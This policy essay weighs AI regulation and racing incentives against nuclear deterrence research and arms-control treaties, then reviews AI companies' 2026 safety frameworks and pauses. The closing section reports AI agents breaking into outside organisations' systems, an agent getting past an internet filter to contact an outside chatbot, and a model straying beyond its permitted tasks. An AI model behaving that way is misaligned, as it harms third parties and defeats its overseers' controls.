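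Former officials and academics have suggested ways to separate safety rules from the interests of large companies. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and encourage competition. The agency could still come under the influence of the companies it regulates, but it would at least have a duty to consider how its rules affect their smaller rivals.

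### Slowing down without new rules

Sacks doesn't object to companies slowing down on their own. In September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, in a post that Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and need neither an exemption from antitrust law nor an approval system, and that fear of lawsuits and demand for reliable products should make them careful enough. He also thought China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement".

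Events since then have weakened the claim about a duopoly. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was delaying its next model. Two companies that slow down can therefore fall behind a third. If all three agreed to slow down, they might violate the antitrust law that Sacks does not want to relax.

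Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent ordinary harm, but lawsuits come after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Lawmakers can also combine liability with safety rules. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's proposal, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule.

Sacks also objects to giving officials power over AI models. In November he predicted that officials would make companies address "disinformation" and "dissonant thought" before releasing a model, and that the result would be a censorship state, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A power to block models could be misused, but the American government already restricts models without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 it invoked export controls against Anthropic, which then had to take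 its newest models offline, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics. A statute could define the grounds for such an order and, as negotiators in Congress have proposed, let companies challenge it in federal court.

### Keeping a lead and spending it later

President Trump has largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). He has also argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. In June, Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through too much regulation, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

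People who take the dangers seriously may still want their country to keep its lead, because precautions may achieve more later, when researchers can study the systems that are actually dangerous. A country that is far ahead at that point has time to pause, but one that has already given up its lead may have to choose between safety and defeat. This is the argument for Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of the lead when it matters most.

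Amodei accepts much of this reasoning but concludes that export controls should preserve the lead and legislation should make sure that companies use it for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay shows why a company can't do this alone. The delay uses up only about 12% to 23% of an American lead of six to twelve months over China, but it may use up most of Anthropic's lead over American competitors. Only a rule for all American companies would let the country use its lead for safety without penalizing the most careful company, so the argument for keeping a lead supports binding limits at home.

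The lead over China would leave little time for caution. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. If each wait delayed progress by the full period and China did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

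A government that plans to use its lead to stop later also needs to know what would make it stop, and it will be deciding when to do so under pressure from a rival close behind. Barnett and Scher list measuring the lead, and recognising that the project has become too dangerous, among the unsolved problems of an American race to superintelligence. Critics raise the same difficulties of measurement and interpretation against red lines, but here the party with the most to gain from continuing would be judging itself.

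Lighter regulation may not preserve America's lead over China. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause. He thinks the United States should at least consider working with China. If he is right about the cause, an American government that postpones precautions will have a smaller lead to give up when it decides to take them.

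## What nuclear rivalries and arms treaties show

No rivals have yet kept a binding limit on AI capabilities, so evidence about the side effects of such limits comes from older rivalries. Pairs of nuclear-armed states can show whether safety from all-out war emboldens rivals, and arms treaties can show whether rivals shift their effort to weapons the treaty doesn't limit.

### Conflicts between nuclear states

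Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) is an influential statistical test of Snyder's paradox. Each observation was a pair of countries in a single year, such as India and Pakistan in 1995. Rauchhaus used a regression to estimate how nuclear weapons changed the odds of a war or a lesser dispute, controlling for other influences on conflict. Disputes and wars were both more likely if only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons. If both had them, the odds of war fell steeply but the countries took more risks in smaller disputes, as Snyder had predicted.

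The estimated effect on war was far too large to believe. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward 2017), a paper for the US Air War College, reports the estimate's 95% confidence interval, in which non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than nuclear pairs. Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear states. When an event never happens in one group, lowering the estimated odds for that group always makes this kind of regression fit slightly better, so there is no best estimate and the result depends on where the software stops.

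A record without wars is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with a total of 1,115 years in which both states had the weapons. If an ordinary pair of countries starts a war once in 10,000 years on average, the nuclear pairs would have had about an 89% chance of avoiding war over those 1,115 years even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

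Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the analysis with more suitable methods, including a regression that can handle an event that never occurs. Steward reports two versions of their estimate, which differ in whether the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 counts as a war:

| Kargil | Odds of war for non-nuclear pairs, relative to nuclear pairs | 95% confidence interval |
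|---|---|---|
| Not counted as a war | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Counted as a war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

A ratio above 1 would mean that nuclear pairs are more peaceful. Both intervals are wide and include 1, so neither version shows that nuclear weapons prevent or cause war. Reclassifying one small conflict, Kargil, is enough to reverse the estimate, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. The usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths. Bailo and Goldsmith cite a count of more than 1,000, whereas *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, which describes a newer data set, gives a total that may be as low as 352.

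Smaller disputes matter more for the question of emboldening. Bell and Miller (2013) explain that their result here differs from Rauchhaus's for another reason. They controlled for how much each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons, and then found that nuclear pairs were not significantly more likely than others to clash at low levels. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought three wars by 1971, so their later clashes may be due more to their existing rivalry than to nuclear weapons.

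Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think that states with new arsenals widen their interests and get into disputes with countries they had not fought before. But a later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this emboldening effect was not robust, and that nuclear-armed states were instead less likely to be the targets of military disputes.

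Rauchhaus's study and Bell and Miller's both compared nuclear pairs with almost every other pair of countries. Bailo and Goldsmith object that countries such as Tanzania and Turkey would have little reason to fight whatever weapons they had, while some nuclear pairs, such as France and the United Kingdom, are allies. On their scale of conflict, which runs from 0 to 6, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. But India and Pakistan average 3.54 over 21 years. That pair accounts for about a quarter of all the conflict among nuclear pairs, but only 2% of the yearly observations of them.

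In a 2015 draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager avoid this problem by comparing pairs of nuclear states with each other. This is also closer to Snyder's claim, which was about how stable a nuclear balance is, not whether one exists. In their main measure, a pair is stable if each state can deliver nuclear weapons to the other's territory, and unstable if one cannot. Between 1950 and 1992, nuclear states had 46 disputes in which they threatened, displayed or used force. Stable pairs were about ten times as likely as unstable ones to have such a dispute in a given year.

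This is the strongest statistical support for the paradox, but 46 disputes is a small number, and all date from the Cold War or its immediate aftermath. States that can reach each other with nuclear weapons also tend to be large powers with global interests, which gives them more to quarrel about. Kroenig and Trager report that their result holds after controlling for other factors. They also acknowledge that other models of nuclear crises predict the opposite, because fear of escalation can restrain the stronger side and so encourage the weaker one.

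Bailo and Goldsmith studied three pairs of rivals to see whether nuclear weapons embolden states. To estimate how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had after 1990 without nuclear weapons, they blended the records of other rivals, mainly Egypt and Israel (57%) and Greece and Turkey (32%), until the blend resembled India and Pakistan's actual record of conflict before 1990. After that date, actual conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while conflict in the blend hardly changed.

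The jump doesn't mean the fighting became deadlier. The measure treats all wars with at least 1,000 deaths alike and averages over five years, so persistent skirmishing can score higher than one large war. India and Pakistan's wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than Kargil but score lower. Bailo and Goldsmith also date the start of an insurgency in Kashmir to 1987, before they count Pakistan as a nuclear state.

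The same method showed no increase in conflict between China and India after India acquired nuclear weapons in 1988. Between the United States and North Korea, conflict after 2006 was lower than in the blend, although the data end in 2010. Bailo and Goldsmith had expected nuclear weapons to embolden a weaker state that cared more about the dispute than its rival did. Pakistan and North Korea both fit that description, but the expected increase appeared only in Pakistan's case.

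All these tests may miss some conflict, because states can also fight indirectly, for instance by arming a rival's enemies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. So a stable nuclear balance does not generally seem to produce more open clashes, but it may encourage rivals to act through others. If an AI agreement had a similar effect, governments might leave theft and sabotage to hackers they could disown.

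### Kargil and the fighting of May 2025

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. India fought to recover them but kept its forces on its side of the line. Many scholars saw the war as an example of Snyder's paradox, because two states that could not risk a nuclear war had fought a small conventional one.

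Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that Pakistan was emboldened by the risk of nuclear escalation, rather than by confidence that a war would stay conventional. If both governments had been sure that it would, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would have given it little protection against India's stronger army, so Pakistan should have been cautious and India should have hit back hard. Instead, Pakistan acted boldly and India held back. In Kapur's account, a full-scale war might well have become nuclear, so Pakistan could seize a little territory and expect India not to invade. The danger also attracted foreign governments, which Pakistan hoped would mediate and get it a better settlement than it could win alone.

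In Cold War Europe, Western governments relied on nuclear weapons to deter what they saw as larger Soviet conventional forces, so a stable nuclear balance threatened to embolden the stronger side. Whether stability emboldens anyone may therefore depend on whether the stronger or the weaker side wants to change the status quo. Kapur adds that the danger of escalation encourages the weaker side only up to a point. Pakistan would not risk even a border raid if it were likely to start a nuclear war at once.

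If Snyder's logic applies, an AI agreement that makes catastrophe less likely encourages small provocations, but if Kapur's applies, it discourages them, because victims are less afraid to hit back. This can also happen in Schram's model.

Scholars disagree about what the two governments were thinking during the Kargil war, so it can't settle which explanation is right. Kapur (2008) quotes V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, as saying that political leaders wanted international support. Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, doubts that world opinion was enough to restrain India and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason for its restraint. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that conventional military considerations and politics, not the new arsenal, drove both sides' choices. The war shows that two nuclear states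 can fight a limited war, but not that nuclear weapons caused it.

India showed less restraint in later crises. It raided militant camps just across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a target inside Pakistan proper in 2019. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other's military bases and fought with missiles, drones and aircraft until a ceasefire on 10 May.

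Either theory can explain the May 2025 conflict. By Snyder's logic, India struck because it didn't expect a nuclear response. By Kapur's, militants could attack because Pakistan's arsenal had long protected the country from invasion. But the conflict does show that earlier restraint gave little guidance about what would happen next. India stayed on its side of the Line of Control in 1999, but in 2025 it attacked air bases deep inside Pakistan. Rivals that survive several crises may conclude that they can safely go further in the next one.

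*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998. After Kargil, it lists five more militarised crises, in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. None of the six became nuclear, which is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. Steward calculates that if each nuclear crisis had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still be about a 70% chance of getting through three in a row without one. For six crises, the chance would be about 53%.

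### Battleships and cruisers

Displacement is easier to find in the historical record than emboldening, because governments usually know how many ships and missiles they have built, even when nobody knows why a rival held back. But not all competition below the nuclear level is displacement. Schram notes that the Warsaw Pact and NATO spent enormous sums on conventional forces throughout the Cold War. They did so because each expected a conventional attack, and they had begun long before any treaty limited their nuclear arsenals. Treaties that set a limit at a known date are a better test of displacement.

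The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers also agreed, with few exceptions, not to start building any new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years. A cruiser could weigh no more than 10,000 tons and carry no gun larger than eight inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

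Navies soon treated the largest permitted cruiser as the standard one. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because the British and Americans could not agree on cruiser limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped the number of heavy cruisers, meaning those with guns larger than 6.1 inches:

| | New heavy cruisers begun between the two treaties | Heavy cruisers allowed by the London treaty |
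|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | 15 |
| Japan | 12 | 12 |
| United States | 10 | 18 |

The London treaty came too late to prevent much of the building. Britain and Japan had already started as many new heavy cruisers as it allowed them, and it allowed the United States to build more. It did stop a further race, and it capped the total tonnage of light cruisers so that navies could not build unlimited numbers of those instead. But France and Italy did not accept its cruiser limits. Japan designed its Mogami class as light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, then replaced those guns with eight-inch ones after the treaties had lapsed.

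Navies would have built many cruisers even without the treaty. Britain needed them to protect shipping across its empire, and had built large ones during the First World War that other navies wanted to match. The treaty probably affected the size of the new ships more than their number. Once navies could no longer compete by building bigger battleships, the best remaining way to outclass a rival was to build cruisers as large as the treaty allowed.

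Even so, the shift was small compared with what the treaty stopped. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the negotiations by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. Some were old and others were unfinished, and the final terms differed slightly. The London treaty allowed the same navies about 435,000 tons of heavy cruisers, less than a quarter of that tonnage. Japan spent close to a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921, so the treaty also relieved it of a race it could hardly afford.

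The effort put into aircraft carriers turned out to matter more. The Washington Naval Treaty let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, within separate limits on carrier tonnage. Most admirals still saw carriers as support for battleships. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and, after an earthquake wrecked the second battlecruiser, the battleship *Kaga*. Both ships took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Governments may therefore misjudge which activity is less dangerous, and a limit on one can free valuable resources for the other.

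The limits eased the naval race during the 1920s, but the Washington treaty let a government withdraw by giving two years' notice. Japan wanted to escape the limits and gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on battleships lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Launchers and warheads

The Soviet–American Interim Agreement of 1972, usually known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States could keep its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement set separate ceilings for missiles on submarines. It did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry.

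Both sides were adopting multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. American defence officials put the number of strategic warheads, including bombs on aircraft, at roughly these levels:

| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The combined total rose by almost three-quarters in seven years, although the number of American missile launchers hardly changed. The agreement did not cause most of the American increase. The United States flight-tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. By 1972, it already planned to put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, or about 6,600 warheads in all.

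The Soviet Union began flight-testing its own MIRVs only in 1973. It would probably have followed the American example even without an agreement, but the freeze gave it another reason, because adding warheads to each missile was now the main way to increase its missile force. American cruise missiles are a clearer case of displacement. Soon after the agreement, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile that submarines could launch, a type of weapon the agreement did not cover.

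In one respect, MIRVs made the most dangerous competition worse. Suppose each side has 1,000 land-based missiles and needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires everything can destroy at most half of its opponent's missiles and has none of its own left. With three warheads on each missile, it can target all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Striking first therefore becomes more attractive. Missiles on submarines, which neither side could reliably find, kept this from undermining deterrence altogether.

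Negotiators had foreseen the problem. In 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but still allow tests, which it needed in order to catch up. Neither side accepted the other's version. They could agree only on a ceiling on launchers, even though warheads do the damage.

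Later agreements did cover the warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type. The US Senate never approved it, but both sides largely observed it for several years. START I was signed in 1991, nineteen years after SALT I. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and large reductions followed.

It is hard to say whether SALT I made the world safer overall. It ended a build-up in which the Soviet Union had added well over a hundred land-based launchers in some years, and it gave both governments practice in negotiating and monitoring limits. But the number of warheads rose, and land-based missiles became more tempting targets. The freeze probably helped most by making later agreements possible, though nobody in 1972 could have counted on those agreements.

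### Tests in the atmosphere and underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Official counts show how testing continued:

| | Tests up to the end of 1962 | Tests in 1963 | Tests from 1964 on |
|---|---|---|---|
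| United States | 300 | 47 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 |

The two countries carried out more than twice as many tests after 1963 as before. Their yearly average also rose, from 29 between 1945 and 1962 to about 41 between 1964 and 1992. But they never again came close to the 175 tests of 1962, when both were testing intensively after a three-year pause.

The United States had begun moving its tests underground before the treaty. Its last test in the atmosphere took place in November 1962, nine months before the signing. The Soviet Union conducted only two of its 221 tests before the treaty underground, and all 494 of its tests afterward. The treaty therefore probably moved Soviet testing underground. It did not necessarily increase testing, since both countries were developing many new weapons and would have wanted to test them anyway.

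The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced fallout, which had alarmed people all over the world, by moving tests underground. Displacement was harmless in this respect, because the same explosion is much less of a threat to public health underground. France and China did not sign, and they continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had. But the treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. Both superpowers went on designing smaller and more accurate systems, including some that carried several warheads.

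Closing this gap took much longer than limiting cruisers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not come into force until 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

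### Treaties with less displacement

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the superpowers signed on the same day as SALT I, left them less room to shift their competition to related systems. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one site. It also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, so neither side could escape the limit by putting its interceptors somewhere else.

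The United States built its one missile defence site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. No large rival programme replaced either, partly because missile defence did not work well enough to be worth the cost. A limit on something that neither side greatly wants will displace little competition. Offensive weapons continued to multiply, but American plans for MIRVs were older than the treaty. The treaty weakened the case for MIRVs, since their main official justification was to get through Soviet defences.

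The ABM Treaty permitted research. In 1983 President Reagan announced a large programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space, and his officials argued for a looser reading of the treaty so that they could test more. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. A broad limit with few ways around it may last for decades, but governments can still reconsider it once they think the forbidden technology has become useful.

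The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and required both countries to destroy those they had. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal, so competition could have moved there, but neither side rushed to build more of them. In 1991 both announced that they would remove most shorter-range nuclear weapons from their ships.

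This may owe less to the treaty's design than to its timing. Soviet–American relations were improving rapidly as the Cold War ended, and the Soviet economy was in crisis, so the two governments had less reason to compete anywhere. When relations worsened again, the gap in the treaty mattered more. Russia developed long-range cruise missiles for its ships and, according to the United States, a ground-launched one that violated the treaty. China, which had never been a party, built up a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

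### What carries over to AI

Rivals shifted their effort most easily when the permitted activity served the same purpose as the forbidden one and they already had the means to do it. Shipyards could switch to cruisers, MIRVs were ready before SALT I, and the United States had already learned to test underground. AI developers under a cap on pretraining would be in a similar position, since they already know how to improve models through post-training. Shifting would be harder if an agreement also covered the possible substitutes, as the ABM Treaty did.

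The budgets behind these weapons suggest that displacement is seldom complete. In the contest over two prizes, all the effort moves only if rivals cannot save any of it. The US Congress could save money in the 1920s, and it was slow to pay for cruisers even though the treaty allowed them. The unfinished battlecruisers were more like a fixed budget, because scrapping the hulls would have wasted most of the money already spent on them. A company's existing data centres are like those hulls, but the company can still save the money it would spend on data centres it has not yet ordered, as Congress could with the cruisers.

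SALT I is the closest parallel among these treaties to a cap on computing power. Satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not how many warheads were inside. Similarly, an inspector might count the chips in a data centre without learning how capable its models are. Better algorithms get more capability from a fixed number of chips, just as MIRVs put more warheads on a fixed number of launchers. Algorithmic progress is harder to detect in one way, because a new MIRV system needed flight tests that the other side could observe from a distance, whereas developers can test a new algorithm indoors.

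A violation may be hard to detect even when the weapons are easy to count. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a thousand tons, and a ship's weight is not obvious from the dock. AI capabilities are even harder to measure. Rival navies also knew that a scrapped battleship was gone, but AI models can be copied, so a developer that deletes one cannot easily prove that no copy exists.

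AI also leaves less time to correct a mistake. Negotiators needed eight years to limit the number of heavy cruisers, and nineteen to agree on a warhead limit that both sides ratified. Suppose again that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a forbidden ability by two-thirds each year. In eight years, the requirement would fall more than six-thousandfold. An AI agreement might become irrelevant before the next conference unless it could extend its limits to new activities within months.

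AI also differs from battleships and missiles in who buys it. States ordered those weapons, and shipyards and arms companies had few other customers for them, so a government that accepted a limit could stop placing orders and save money. Frontier AI companies have millions of customers, and investors who expect a return, so a government that accepts a limit must also stop its companies from building products that others will pay for. Those companies will search persistently for permitted products to sell, which a navy's budget office has no reason to do.

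A government has more power over a company than any treaty had over a state. Japan could leave the naval treaties by giving notice, and no court could stop it. A company must obey the law of the country where it has its staff and data centres, although it can lobby to change the law or try to move. National limits on companies may therefore be harder to escape than the arms treaties were, but an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would share the treaties' weakness.

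## What AI developers have done under their own limits

AI developers have mostly written their own limits and can each change them, whereas governments agreed the naval and nuclear limits with their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its policy, an OpenAI model reached the highest danger level in the company's framework, and both companies stopped or delayed some of their work. These events are the nearest thing to direct evidence of what happens when an AI developer holds back.

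### How a company's safety framework works

A safety framework sets out a company's if-then commitments. It usually names a dangerous level of ability, a way to test for it and the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. Most also have a rule on stopping if the safeguards fall short.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI designs its tests to bring out everything a model can do, because a test that missed some abilities could make a dangerous model look safe. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during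 development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, found that the companies differ on what they promise to stop:

| What the company promises to stop if safeguards are inadequate | Companies |
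|---|---|
| Release and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Release only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

The table describes Anthropic's policy before it changed in 2026. By then, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit. METR's list of companies with published frameworks has twelve entries, so at least eight signatories had not published the framework they promised. None of the twelve is Chinese, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai was among the signatories that had not published one.

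California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but the company still writes them. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its legal document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond the law. Courts may therefore be least able to enforce the strictest promises.

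### Duties that depend on rivals

A framework can let a company lower its standards if a competitor behaves worse. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective".

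OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in May 2026. The clause may have changed since then, because Axios reported that August that the company was revising its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

The reasoning behind the clause is that another dangerous model adds little harm if a similar one is already on the market. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could cause the others to lower their standards most of the way to its own.

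Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains stricter commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, because a careless rival can reduce OpenAI's duties. Anthropic's clause is the safer one to copy, although Anthropic itself judges when it is confident enough.

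A rival's release can also affect whether a model crosses a company's threshold, depending on the baseline the company uses. For biological threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A competitor's new model changes neither baseline. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under a literal reading of that phrase, a dangerous Meta model could drop below the threshold as soon as a competitor released one that gave the same help.

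### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the company replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

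Anthropic justifies giving up its pledge by pointing to the same race problem that leads others to propose agreed limits. It fears that a developer that paused alone would lose its competitive position and also its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do, before it had lost its position by keeping the pledge.

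The pledge may also have been close to taking effect. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. This doesn't prove that the company changed the policy to avoid a pause, but the pledge was about to become much harder to keep.

In its new policy, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for the industry, so it could keep every promise and still fall short of what it considers safe. One threshold applies when AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or when automated research doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic promises that it will then pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and have an outside expert review its risk reports. For the industry, it recommends that a developer be able to make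 a strong case that stealing the model would not make even a group backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's reasoning about theft also suggests that each powerful state that joins a credible safety regime could make the limit easier for everyone else to obey. The company would set security requirements according to the strongest likely attackers outside the regime, so developers inside it would not have to treat one another as threats.

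The revision is good evidence that competition can lead a company to weaken its promise. It is much weaker evidence about a shared limit with penalties, since Anthropic said it changed course because its rivals had made no matching commitment.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June the company thought a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. By then, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

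### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level it had set for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at that level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

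OpenAI's framework allowed it to release Astra because the Critical level only makes safeguards compulsory, and the company judged that it had enough of them. The threshold affected who could use which abilities but did not stop OpenAI from building the model. Under the red line on cyberattacks that scientists proposed in Beijing, the test would have been whether Astra could carry out a damaging attack on its own, regardless of any restrictions on its users.

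The decision also let OpenAI keep competing by selling Astra for programming, research and office work while withholding its most dangerous functions. This is a mild and probably welcome form of displacement, since customers got a useful model without those functions. But OpenAI had still developed them, so the restrictions would not lengthen its breakout time under a later limit on capability.

### The pauses of August and September

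In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) notes. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Astra's release began six days after that hold ended, so work towards a product had continued.

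Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The two companies held back at about the same time, but each was responding to its own accidents. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

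On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman agreed within hours, as did Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The release was not necessarily hypocritical, because a company can favour a common limit while refusing to limit itself alone, but it shows how little an endorsement commits anyone to do.

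OpenAI stopped more of its work later that month, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and announced that it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It intended to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

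This broad pause covered only the most capable models, so OpenAI could still work on weaker ones. The company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A company that shelves a release can still keep the model and what it learned from building it.

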